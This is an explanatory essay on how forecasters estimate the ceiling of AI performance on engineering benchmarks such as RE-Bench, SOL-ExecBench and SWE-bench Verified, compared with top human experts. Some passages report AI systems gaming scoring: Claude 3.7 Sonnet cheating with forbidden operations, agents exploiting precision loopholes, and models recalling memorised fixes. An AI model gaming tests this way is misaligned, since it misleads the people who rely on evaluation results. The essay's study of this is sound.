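# Estimating the upper limits of AI performance on engineering tasks relative to top human experts

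## What a performance ceiling is and why forecasts need one

A performance ceiling is the highest score that any system, human or machine, could reach on a task or test. Forecasters predicting when software engineering will be automated need to estimate it because they often start from a trend in AI test scores. That trend has to flatten somewhere, and the level at which it flattens affects when it reaches lower scores. Nobody has observed the ceiling for most engineering work. People can time experts and score existing AI systems, but they have to infer what is possible beyond those results.

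Suppose a program takes 100 seconds to run, a typical expert can cut that to 20 seconds, and the best expert can cut it to 10. Suppose also that no program could do this job in less than 4 seconds, because the computer needs that long just to read the data from memory.

The 10 seconds is the level of the top human, meaning the expert with the best average performance at the task. The 4 seconds is the ceiling, so an AI could beat the top human at this job by a factor of at most 2.5.

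These numbers can change independently. If the company hires someone who averages 8 seconds, the gap between the top human and the ceiling shrinks to a factor of 2, but the ceiling stays the same. On a different program, the best expert might also reach 10 seconds while the hard limit is 9.5. An AI that reaches 10 seconds matches the best expert on both programs, but it could still become two and a half times as fast on the first and has almost nothing left to gain on the second. We can't distinguish these cases from the expert's time alone.

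### Scores that stop at 100% and scores that keep rising

Many engineering tests consist of pass/fail tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of writing a script that converts data files from one format to another, working out the rules from sample files. This takes a skilled person a little under an hour. The score on a set of such tasks is the share solved, so it can't exceed 100%. Two AI systems that solve every task get the same score, even if one could handle far harder work.

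Speeding up the 100-second program is an open-ended task. The score rises whenever someone finds a faster version, and it can exceed the best score any human has achieved.

The same task can fall on either side, depending on how the examiner scores it. Another task in the paper is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies, with a 30-fold improvement as the target. The work is open-ended, but with a pass mark at 30-fold, a 100-fold improvement gets no extra credit. Kwa and colleagues, who did the study for METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, converted all their continuous scores to passes and fails in this way, using cut-offs that represented human performance. This suited their aim of comparing success rates on short and long tasks, but it discards the information needed to estimate a ceiling, since a result barely above the human level and a result far above it both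 count as one pass.

The ceiling of a task can differ from the ceiling of the test that measures it. If the examiner in the invented example gives full marks for any time under 12 seconds, the test's ceiling is below the best expert's level, even though times as low as 4 seconds are possible. An AI with full marks may therefore still have room to improve at the task. A test can also overstate the ceiling, because a system that tricks the scoring program may score higher than honest work could.

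### RE-Bench

The main forecast in this area rests on RE-Bench, METR's set of seven open-ended tasks in AI research engineering. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, chose it because the tasks resemble the daily work of engineers at AI companies, such as writing training scripts and making code run faster. They also valued its high ceiling and the human results available for comparison with AI scores. Those results come from baseliners, people whom researchers pay to attempt benchmark tasks, who had up to eight hours per task.

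| Task | What the engineer or AI has to do | Raw score | In the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a script that trains a language model run faster without changing its behaviour | Logarithm of running time | Yes |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write fast code for one calculation on a graphics chip | Logarithm of running time | Yes |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model whose word table is scrambled | log(loss − 1.5) | Yes |
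| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn a small, old language model into a useful chatbot | Share of comparisons won | Yes |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Get the older model GPT-3.5 to solve programming contest problems | Share of 175 problems solved | Yes |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Predict the best settings for a large training run from much smaller ones | Loss plus error of the prediction | No |
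| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a text-predicting model without division or exponentiation | log(loss − 1.5) | No |

"Loss" is a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Raw scores in such different units do not average, and RE-Bench therefore uses normalised scores. The starting code that everyone receives counts as 0. A score of 1 corresponds to a reference solution, a strong solution by an engineer, and, as AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) points out, the maximum lies higher than that. In between and beyond, the rule is

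normalised score = (raw score − raw score of starting code) ÷ (raw score of reference solution − raw score of starting code).

A ceiling score depends on the scoring formula, so a statement like "the ceiling is 2" is meaningful only alongside that formula. Suppose the reference solution for the 100-second program takes 20 seconds, the best expert's takes 10, and the ceiling is 4. If the raw score is the logarithm of running time, the expert scores log(100/10) ÷ log(100/20), or about 1.43, and the ceiling is exactly 2. If the raw score is plain seconds, the same two programs score 1.125 and 1.2. The room above the top human is therefore 0.57 points on the logarithmic scale and 0.075 on the plain one.

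The scoring formulas also differ in whether they limit the score. The chatbot and contest tasks have a fixed maximum, because nobody can win more than 100% of comparisons or solve more than 175 of 175 problems, though a perfect result may well be out of reach. Running time has no such arithmetic limit. With the formula log(loss − 1.5), the score improves without bound as the loss approaches 1.5, but the formula is undefined below 1.5, so choosing that number was in effect a guess about how good a model could get. An average RE-Bench score combines tasks with all three kinds of formula.

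Lifland and Jurkovic dropped two of the seven tasks because of problems with scoring. Their forecast allows an AI system to make many attempts and keep the one with the best score, a method called Best-of-K. They accept this as fair because the human baseliners could also check their scores as they worked. But a model can do well on the Scaling Law Experiment through a lucky guess, and enough attempts will produce one. On the Restricted Architecture task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Anthropic model that then held the record on the benchmark, reliably cheated by using forbidden operations, and METR had not found a prompt that stopped it.

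Kwa and colleagues kept the Restricted Architecture task and judged that the cheating made no meaningful difference to their results. But they had 170 tasks and needed only a pass or fail from each. In an average of seven open-ended scores, one inflated score can seriously mislead anyone using that average to judge how high scores can go. Leaving the two tasks out seems right, although the forecast is then based on only five tasks, each contributing a fifth of the average.

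### Time horizon and the two coding milestones

Forecasters also use a measure called the time horizon. An AI's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the AI completes half the time, and its 80% horizon is the same measure for tasks it completes 80% of the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4's 50% horizon as about 4 minutes. Time horizons do not measure how long the AI takes or how long it can work unattended.

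Time-horizon measurements also have a test ceiling. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, extrapolates METR's trend and follows its source's fitting rule by leaving out every model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. METR's tasks were too short to measure those models reliably, so the cutoff reflects a limit of the test rather than a limit the models had reached in software engineering.

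The April 2025 forecast concerns a milestone called superhuman coder (SC). An AI system qualifies if a company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 100 such engineers would run 3,000 agents, each finishing in a day what would take the best engineer a month, for a combined output equal to that of 90,000 copies of the best engineer. The tasks include carrying out experiments in any researcher's area of expertise, but not deciding which ones are worth running.

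The definition of a superhuman coder uses the top human as its benchmark, not the ceiling. Given the 100-second program, a superhuman coder would have to deliver the 10-second version 30 times sooner than the best expert does, but it would not have to find the 4-second version. It is superhuman because of its speed and numbers, and the definition does not require its code to be better than the best engineer's.

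In December 2025 the forecasters changed their headline milestone to the automated coder (AC), which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines as an AI that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. Under this definition, an AC placed in the present day with 5% of the company's computing power would get as much coding done alone as the human coders would without AI help. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the milestone more simply as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

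For the company with 100 engineers, then, an automated coder has to match the total output of all 100, good and mediocre, while a superhuman coder has to match 90,000 copies of the best one. An automated coder could therefore presumably fall short of the top human on some tasks and make up for it by doing more work.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the August revision of the forecast, describes the superhuman coder as "similar but somewhat stronger", although the two milestones look very far apart on paper. One reason may be that the forecasters expect AI work to get cheaper and faster very quickly once an AI can do it at all. In the 2025 forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic each gave a median estimate of six or seven months of progress, at the 2024 pace, to get from human cost and speed to the 30-fold figures. Readers who doubt that such savings come so easily have reason to treat the milestones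 as further apart than the forecasters do.

### Who makes the forecasts and where the ceiling comes in

Most of this work comes from one small group, the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recounts. Its best-known product is AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025 alongside a timelines forecast. Contributors to the forecast included Eli Lifland, who has a strong record in forecasting competitions, and Nikola Jurkovic, a co-author of METR's time-horizon paper. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch supplied their own estimates. The group replaced the forecast with the AI Futures Model in December 2025 and has revised the model twice in 2026.

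The group has used both measures, which raise different problems. Time horizons have no top score, so a forecaster extending the trend has to decide what horizon is long enough. According to the August 2026 update, it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

To forecast progress on a benchmark like RE-Bench, a forecaster needs a value for the ceiling itself. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve to the record scores over time. This is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then fast, then levels off. They had to choose the level at which it flattens, and because they did not know it, they sampled it from a bell curve centred on 2.0. They then calculated when the fitted curve reaches 1.5, the score at which they call the benchmark saturated, and added time for the differences between a benchmark and real engineering work. The 1.5 is also their estimate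 of what the best human would average. It corresponds to the 10 seconds in the invented example, and 2.0 corresponds to the 4 seconds, except that here both numbers are estimates.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, fitted curves of the same family to several benchmarks. For the pass/fail benchmarks, they could set the ceiling at 1, because a model can't solve more than 100% of the tasks. For RE-Bench they had to choose a ceiling, and they chose 1.67, which leaves room for a score of 1.5. If the true ceiling were 1.4, a curve with that ceiling would level off below 1.5, and the method would give no date for reaching a score of 1.5.

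## How the best human is placed on the scale

Lifland and Jurkovic started from the scores of METR's baseliners. The median score was 0.12 after two hours of work and 0.66 after eight, so a typical baseliner with a full working day got about two-thirds of the way from the starting code to the reference solution. About one run in ten scored above 1.22, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that a score of 1.5 beats roughly 95% of runs.

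The same 1.5 can look too low as an estimate of the best human's average score with eight hours per task, because a few runs scored higher. The forecasters attribute the difference to high scores being easier to get on some tasks than others, and to the same person doing better on some attempts than others.

The number 1.5 came from estimates of the individual tasks' ceilings, not from either of these points. Those estimates averaged 1.67, and the forecasters went somewhat lower because they wanted a saturation level that they could be confident was reachable. They then read the result as the best human's average, without showing how to calculate it from the baseliners' scores. The figure is still a judgement, although Jurkovic had some first-hand experience to draw on because he had attempted RE-Bench tasks as a baseliner.

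### Why the best run is not the best person

A person's score on a single run depends partly on skill, meaning what they would average over many attempts, and partly on luck, meaning whatever went unusually well or badly that day. The highest score in a large group usually comes from someone who was both very skilled and lucky.

Suppose 70 people each attempt a task once and average 0.66. Suppose also that skill and luck each have a standard deviation of 0.3, so that about two-thirds of people are within 0.3 of the average in skill, and likewise for luck. If skill and luck are independent, the standard deviation of the scores is

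√(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42.

If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 70 is on average about 2.37 standard deviations above the mean. The best run is therefore at 1.66, about 1.0 above the mean. Skill and luck contribute equally to the spread, so on average each accounts for half of that lead. If the record holder tried again with average luck, we should expect a score of about 1.16.

The most skilled of the 70 is probably someone other than the record holder. That person's average score would be about 0.3 × 2.37 ≈ 0.71 above the mean, or 1.37. Using the record run as the top-human score would overstate this average by about 0.3, and retesting only the record holder would understate it by about 0.2.

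The total spread in this example is close to the real one. If 0.66 and 1.22 are the median and 90th percentile of the eight-hour runs, a bell curve fitted to them has a standard deviation of 0.44. It is harder to say how much of that spread is skill. One clue comes from *Individual Differences Limit Predicting Well-being and Productivity Using Software Repositories* (2021), an industrial study that tried to predict developers' daily output, counted in commits (saved changes to the code), lines of code and files changed. The measured factors, including questionnaire answers about well-being, explained 3% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation). Allowing for differences between individual developers as well raised this to 52%.

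An eight-hour run is also a day's work, so an even split between skill and luck seems a reasonable first guess. The guess is rough because lines of code are a poor measure of how good a solution is, and a developer's assignments, unlike a fixed test, change from day to day.

How rare an average of 1.5 is depends heavily on how much of the variance is due to skill. With a standard deviation of 0.44 and half of the variance due to skill, about one person in 300 from the baseliners' population would average 1.5 or more. If skill accounted for three-quarters of the variance, the figure would be about one in 76, and if it accounted for a quarter, about one in 16,000.

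### Who the baseliners were and how they worked

METR's baseliners were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they averaged about five years of relevant experience. Kwa and colleagues think the baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer.

We can't tell from the results of METR's baseliners how they compare with the best engineer at a leading AI company, which is the comparison the superhuman coder milestone requires. The baseliners were outside contractors, and the very best engineers have little reason to take contract work of this kind, so the sample may well include nobody that good. If so, forecasters can't estimate the top-human score from these data alone, however carefully they separate skill from luck, because they have to extrapolate to people METR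 never tested.

Familiarity with the code can matter more than general ability. METR gave outside baseliners several real issues from one of its own code repositories and compared their times with those of the maintainers, the staff who look after that code. The maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast. Adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer about five minutes and a baseliner 93. A harder issue took the maintainer 20 minutes and the baseliner 113, and the baseliner's solution still needed changes before METR could use it. The baseliners often didn't know the tools and had to look them up.

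There were only four such comparisons, and three involved jobs that took a maintainer five minutes. RE-Bench tasks also require little knowledge of a particular codebase, so a gap of that size is unlikely there. But an engineer who writes GPU code every week presumably has a large advantage on the kernel task over an equally able one who has to look up the basics.

Problems with the test set-up also lengthened the baseliners' times, mostly on short tasks. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That is at most about 11 minutes, which can make a short task look several times longer than it is but would be only about 2% of an eight-hour RE-Bench run. Baseliners also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of technical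 details, and this may take up a larger share of the time on long tasks.

The way METR paid its human baseliners affected their effort. It offered bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners, and on tasks with a pass mark this encouraged some people to guess quickly or give up and move on to a task that might pay better. Although METR paid for up to eight hours per task, Kwa and colleagues calculated a 50% time horizon of about 1.5 hours for the baseliners, a figure they consider artificially low. On RE-Bench, METR instead gave people a fixed eight hours and told them to get the highest score they could, which leaves less reason to stop early.

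RE-Bench baseliners could also use AI tools, and Kwa and colleagues warn that this may have raised the scores. The 0.66 is therefore the median for people who could use AI systems from 2024 or earlier. The best human might score lower than the forecasters assume if working without AI, and would surely score higher with the systems of 2026.

The choice of human baseline also strongly affects other parts of the forecast. Extrapolating from METR's tasks and existing baseliners, Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of ten years, while the forecast's figure was six months for real work timed on the best humans with strong incentives. Jurkovic estimated the requirement at 1.5 months. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* states the forecasters' speed standard more precisely, counting an AI as successful at a task only if it is as fast as the median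 person at the AI company who does similar work. In principle, this avoids relying on contractors' speed, but nobody has published times for such people on these tasks.

### How widely programmers differ

If the best engineers are missing from the sample, studies of programmers in general might show how far above the median they are likely to be. The most famous figure is a 28 to 1 ratio between the slowest and fastest debugging times. *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1968) tested whether people debug faster at a terminal than by submitting jobs and waiting two hours for the results. Twelve programmers with an average of seven years' experience each wrote two programs, one to evaluate algebraic equations and one to solve a maze, and debugged one under each condition. The slowest person took 170 hours to debug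 the algebra program, and the fastest took 6.

Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, reanalyzed the raw data. The 28:1 ratio mixes people at terminals with people who had to wait for each result, and the recorded hours included the waiting. Within either group, the largest ratio is 14 to 1. Three of the twelve programmers wrote in assembly language, which is much closer to the machine's instructions than the language the experimenters recommended. Without them, the ratio drops to 9.5 to 1.

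Prechelt also objected more generally to comparing the fastest person with the slowest. That ratio tends to grow as more people take part, because a larger group is more likely to include someone even slower. He preferred to split each group into a faster and a slower half and compare their medians, which gives a ratio of at most 3.3 on the same debugging task.

Prechelt collected 1,491 working times from 614 people on 61 tasks. The slower half typically took about twice as long as the faster half, and the slowest quarter took two to three times as long as the fastest. Many of these people were computer science students, and some finished early at the expense of quality. But Prechelt also cites a 1984 field study by DeMarco and Lister in which 166 professionals from 35 organisations did the same task, and the slower half took 1.9 times as long as the faster half.

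*Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) uses a later experiment of Prechelt's to show how much the answer depends on the comparison. Among people who programmed in Java, times ranged from 3.8 to 63 hours, a ratio of 17. The 75th percentile was 2.55 times the 25th, and the 90th was 3.7 times the 50th. The last figure is the basis for the vignette's claim that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones. But these appear to be percentiles of hours worked. If so, the 90th percentile belongs to a slow programmer, and the 3.7 measures how far slow programmers fall behind the median, not how far the best are ahead of it.

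*Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (2020) notes that researchers have done little work on the question in recent decades. One exception is *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020), in which William Nichols of Carnegie Mellon University used records from training courses to separate differences between developers from one developer's variation between programs. Earlier studies had mostly combined the two. According to the summary in Slashdot's *Programmer Moneyball*, he found that much of the apparent gap between programmers comes from a few very poor performers and from large day-to-day swings in each person's output, and that without these, top programmers are only modestly ahead of normal ones.

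Construx's *Origins of 10X* concedes flaws in the 1968 study but argues that the research still supports the claim of tenfold differences, and Prechelt himself accepts that 9.5 to 1 is about an order of magnitude. To set the top-human score, though, a forecaster needs the gap between the best and the median, not between the best and the worst. A few very slow people can double the best-to-worst ratio without changing the best-to-median ratio.

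These ratios compare working times, while RE-Bench compares scores after a fixed time. The two medians allow a rough conversion. The median score rose by 0.54 between two hours and eight, or 0.27 for each doubling of time. If it kept rising at that rate, the median baseliner would need about 69 hours to reach 1.5, so someone who averages 1.5 in eight hours would be working nearly nine times as fast as the median.

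Prechelt's data imply smaller leads. METR's baseline times are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve). If completion times are generally distributed this way, a two- to threefold gap between the slowest and fastest quarters makes the fastest of 70 people about two to three times as fast as the median, which corresponds to a score of about 0.9 to 1.1 on the conversion above. The fastest of 1,000 would be about three to five times as fast as the median, for a score of about 1.0 to 1.3. Both ranges are well short of 1.5.

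The conversion probably understates the best people, because it treats them as faster versions of the median person. Someone who never thinks of the right trick for a graphics chip won't find it by working longer. In the 1968 experiment, the finished maze programs took between 0.6 and 8 seconds to run, a ratio of 13 to 1, although the experimenters counted any program that passed the tests as finished, however slowly it ran. RE-Bench scores also vary more than typical working times do. One run in ten scored above 1.22, a score that already corresponds to working about four times as fast as the median.

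### How far off 1.5 could be

The spread of RE-Bench scores gives a second estimate. The table shows what the most skilled member of a group would average, assuming a bell curve with a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.44.

| Share of the variance due to skill | Best of 70 people | Best of 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.18 | 1.37 |
| One half | 1.39 | 1.66 |
| Three quarters | 1.56 | 1.89 |

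The forecasters' 1.5 is near the middle of these values, so it's a sensible guess. The largest values are less reliable because they depend on the far end of a bell curve, and real scores bunch up as they approach a task's ceiling. Some of the spread in scores also comes from differences between the tasks, which would largely cancel out in one person's average over all five. Allowing for that would lower the estimates.

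Sampling has the opposite effect. If engineers at the leading AI companies are on average one standard deviation more skilled than METR's baseliners, every estimate would rise by about 0.3, assuming an even split between skill and luck. Having several leading engineers do all five tasks more than once would resolve much of this uncertainty, because their repeat scores would directly separate skill from luck.

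Until someone does that, the top-human average could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.1 to 1.9. The estimate of 1.5 could therefore be off by about 0.4 in either direction, which is about half the distance between the median baseliner and the forecasters' best human.

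## How the best possible result is estimated

Forecasters estimate the ceiling using proofs, hardware calculations, existing records and expert judgement. A proof or hardware calculation gives a level that no solution can beat, and a record gives a level that someone has already reached. The ceiling lies between the two, and forecasters usually need expert judgement to estimate where.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails |
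|---|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | Opinions of people who know the task | A guess at the ceiling, often a range | Experts can't allow for tricks nobody has thought of |
| Proven bound or known optimum | A mathematical proof | A level that no solution can beat | Few engineering tasks have one, and it may be out of reach |
| Hardware limit | Number of operations, amount of data, speed of the chip | The shortest possible running time for one method | A new method or lower precision changes it |
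| Record of best solutions | Dated results of many attempts | A level that is certainly reachable | It doesn't show how much room remains |

### Expert judgement

The RE-Bench forecast relies on judgement to set the ceiling. METR estimated a ceiling for each task in its paper on the benchmark, and Lifland and Jurkovic started from the average of the midpoints of those estimates, which is 1.67. But their forecast uses a bell curve for the ceiling that is centred on 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

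The two figures for the ceiling, 1.67 and 2.0, are not very consistent, because under that bell curve there is only about a 9% chance that the ceiling is 1.67 or lower. The choice between them also affects how far an AI could get ahead of people. If the best human averages 1.5, a ceiling of 1.67 leaves 0.17 points above that level, while a ceiling of 2.0 leaves 0.5, about three times as much.

The forecasters justify their choice by saying that the upper bound "is not known", which explains why they used a range of values but not why they centred it a third of a point above the average estimate. They believed the choice had little effect on the date, so they may not have thought it worth defending. If they had centred the range on 1.67, about a quarter of the sampled ceilings would have been below 1.5, and a curve with a ceiling that low never reaches saturation. With a centre of 2.0, only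 about 2% are that low. This makes the higher centre more convenient, but it isn't evidence that the true ceiling is higher.

A better argument for going above 1.67 is that people who estimate a ceiling can allow only for the tricks they know or can imagine, so they seem more likely to guess too low than too high. It doesn't lead to any particular number, though, and it is weak for the chatbot and contest tasks, where the score has a fixed maximum.

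### Proven bounds and known optima

A mathematical proof can sometimes set a limit on the best possible result. Suppose a program has to sort 12 numbers by comparing them two at a time. The numbers can start in 12! = 479,001,600 different orders. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. Since 2^28 is about 268 million and 2^29 is about 537 million, no method can always succeed with fewer than 29 comparisons.

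Even here, the bound is slightly too low. An exhaustive computer search in the 1960s showed that 29 comparisons are not always enough, and a known method never needs more than 30, so the optimum is exactly 30.

Few engineering tasks allow anything this precise. Multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers) is one of the most studied calculations in computing, but the fewest operations it requires is still unknown. For two grids of 4,096 by 4,096, the standard method takes about 4,000 times as many operations as the grids have entries. Volker Strassen found a method with fewer operations in 1969, and others have improved on it since. The best proofs show only that the number of operations can't be much smaller than the number of entries, which leaves a large gap between the best known methods and the proven minimum.

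Other bounds are true but unhelpful, such as the maximum of 175 solved problems in RE-Bench's contest task.

### Limits set by the hardware

Engineers who write code for graphics chips (GPUs) use a calculation called the roofline model. A program has to do its arithmetic and also move its data in and out of memory. The chip can do both at once, so the program takes at least as long as the slower of the two:

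shortest time = the larger of (operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ bytes per second).

Multiplying the two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices from the earlier example takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 1.37 × 10¹¹, operations, because each of the 4,096² entries in the result needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions. A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second needs at least 0.137 milliseconds to do them. With two bytes per number, the three matrices take up about 101 million bytes, and a chip that moves 8 trillion bytes a second needs only 0.013 milliseconds to move them, so arithmetic sets the limit. If an existing program takes 0.20 milliseconds, nobody can speed up this method on this chip by more than a factor of 0.20 ÷ 0.137, or about 1.46.

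For other calculations, memory speed sets the limit. *CUDABench* (2026) gives the peak speeds of Nvidia's A40 chip as 37.4 trillion operations and 696 billion bytes a second, so the chip can do about 54 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A program that adds up the squared differences between two long lists of four-byte numbers fetches eight bytes for each pair and does three operations on them (subtract, square, add). Even a perfect version would use less than 1% of the chip's arithmetic speed, so faster arithmetic wouldn't make it run faster.

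A hardware limit applies only to one way of doing a calculation. If the second matrix is the first one with its rows and columns swapped, the result is symmetric, so a program can compute half of it and copy the rest. This halves the number of operations and lowers the limit from 0.137 to about 0.069 milliseconds. Using lower precision can also lower the limit. Many AI chips do twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but the rounding errors are larger. Whether the result still counts as a solution depends on how much error the examiner accepts.

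Such changes can alter a ceiling score substantially. Suppose a task uses the logarithm of running time as its raw score, the starting code takes 0.40 milliseconds and the reference solution takes 0.20. With a limit of 0.137 milliseconds, the highest possible normalised score is log(0.40/0.137) ÷ log(0.40/0.20), or about 1.54. If the examiner allows 8-bit numbers and the limit drops to 0.069 milliseconds, the ceiling rises to about 2.54. This increase of 1.0 is about three times the difference between the scores of 1.67 and 2.0 in the RE-Bench forecast.

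Benchmarks from 2025 for AI-written GPU code mostly tested whether the code worked or how it compared with existing software. KernelBench, for example, counts how many of an AI's programs are correct and beat the standard PyTorch software by a given factor. Several benchmarks from 2026 use hardware limits instead. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark from Nvidia, took 235 calculations from 124 AI models and worked out the shortest possible time for each on the company's B200 chip. Their score is

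score = (comparison time − limit) ÷ [(program's time − limit) + (comparison time − limit)],

where the comparison time is that of an existing program. Matching the existing program scores 0.5 and reaching the limit scores 1. In the matrix example, with the 0.20-millisecond program as the comparison, a program that takes 0.16 milliseconds scores about 0.73.

When Lin and colleagues had AI agents write programs and compared them with plain PyTorch versions, the median score was also about 0.73, meaning that a typical program had closed about 63% of the gap to the limit. They found almost no correlation between how much faster a program was than PyTorch and how close it came to the limit, so a large speedup is little help in judging how much room for improvement remains. A program could be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times the minimum time the hardware allows.

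The rest of the gap isn't necessarily room for improvement. A simple roofline limit can be too optimistic because the program may have to fetch some data more than once if the chip's fast internal memory is too small to hold it all. Chips also slow down when they get too hot or draw too much power.

The calculated limit can be too pessimistic as well. Nvidia's method accounts for the size of the matrices but not the numbers in them, and a program may be able to take shortcuts if the data contain many repeats. When a program appears to beat its limit, Lin and colleagues check both the limit and the program, since the program may have exploited a loophole. They rejected 14.5% of the agents' submissions for this reason, most often because they used lower precision than the problem allowed and converted the result back afterwards.

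*CUDABench* is broader, with 500 tasks that include scientific computing and graphics. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) introduces Atrex-Bench, which computes a separate limit for each problem and gives more important programs more weight in the overall score. It also gives its limits version numbers, which is sensible because they change with the hardware and the method.

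This approach is of little use for most of RE-Bench. An engineer could use a graphics chip's specifications to compute a limit for the task of speeding up one calculation on the chip, but not to work out how good a chatbot GPT-2 could become.

### Records and the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a long-running public contest, shows what many people can achieve when they keep improving on each other's work. Contestants train a small language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model must reach a loss of 3.28, a measure of its error in predicting text. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) lists the first 21 records, starting with a 45-minute program by Andrej Karpathy and others. The table gives some of the records up to June 2026, when an AI system built by the company Recursive cut the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds (Wang, 2026).

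| Date | Record in minutes | Speedup since the start |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 | 1 |
| June 2024 | 31.4 | 1.4 |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 | 3.0 |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 | 8.9 |
| January 2025 | 2.93 | 15 |
| About October 2025 | 2.33 | 19 |
| March 2026 | 1.43 | 31 |
| June 2026 | 1.29 | 35 |

The NanoGPT speedrun record stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025 and has since fallen by a factor of 2.3. Before that fall, it was reasonable to think contestants were close to the limit, because they had already applied a long list of improvements. One reader of *How the NanoGPT speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a contestant's account of what happened after the plateau, commented that the contest had seemed saturated after a 15-fold improvement in about eight months.

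Most of the 20% drop came from the contestant who wrote the account, a hobbyist who didn't work in AI, had been studying language models for six months, and described the improvements as "pretty surface level". Others contributed too, including one who used the shortcut for symmetric matrices. The long pause therefore seems to have depended more on who was trying than on any limit on training speed.

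A list of records can't show by itself how near the ceiling is. METR (2026), which classified the 77 records set up to March 2026, points out that we see only the ideas that worked. Six months without a record could mean that hundreds of attempts failed or that hardly anyone tried, and only the first would suggest that the ceiling is near.

METR also classified the ideas behind the 31-fold speedup by depth. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as adjusting settings or switching to a better software library, together gave a speedup of about 21 times, and deeper ideas multiplied that by about 1.5. Techniques that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries gave a factor of 6.7. One of these, a newly released PyTorch tool called FlexAttention, cut the time by 30% in November 2024. An expert asked in May 2024 to estimate the fastest possible time would have had to guess which tools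 other people were about to release.

A hardware limit would also have been a poor guide. The original program trained a model with 124 million parameters on 10 billion tokens (pieces of text). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ operations in total. Eight chips that each do 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 15.5 minutes.

The record fell below this supposed limit in October 2024 and is now about 12 times faster. By early 2025, contestants were reaching the same loss with 0.73 billion tokens, so most of the operations in the original calculation were unnecessary. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that the number of operations used by successive record holders fell roughly in line with the running time. Better use of the chips contributed relatively little to the speedup.

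The best possible result also depends on the rules. In January 2025, when the official record was 2.99 minutes, someone finished in 2.77 minutes by changing how the program splits text into tokens, which the rules forbid. The organisers later banned some software settings and changed how they timed runs, which raised the record from 2.93 to 3.00 minutes.

The cost of further progress may be a better sign that the limit is near than the time since the last record. In a July note, METR (2026) very roughly estimated that each further 1% improvement takes $2,500 of human labour. At that price, halving the time would take 69 of these improvements and cost about $170,000, which is little for an AI company. The price will presumably rise as the easy ideas run out, and a steep rise would suggest that the limit is near.

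### Faulty tests as a hidden ceiling

The best possible score on a pass/fail benchmark can be well below 100% if enough of its tasks have faulty tests that fail correct solutions.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from public Python software projects. An AI gets the code and a description of the problem, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

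In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a fix that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also required fixes for two others.

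If no honest solution can pass those 82 problems and all the others are sound, the benchmark's ceiling is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, less than 3 points below this ceiling, and it had risen by only 6 points in six months. A forecaster who assumed a ceiling of 100% could easily have concluded that AI progress in coding was slowing, when much of the remaining 19 points could not be earned honestly.

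But models can also exceed the best honestly achievable score by recalling material from their training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a setting called edit_only that the description never mentioned, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some problems or their original fixes, so they had seen those problems in training.

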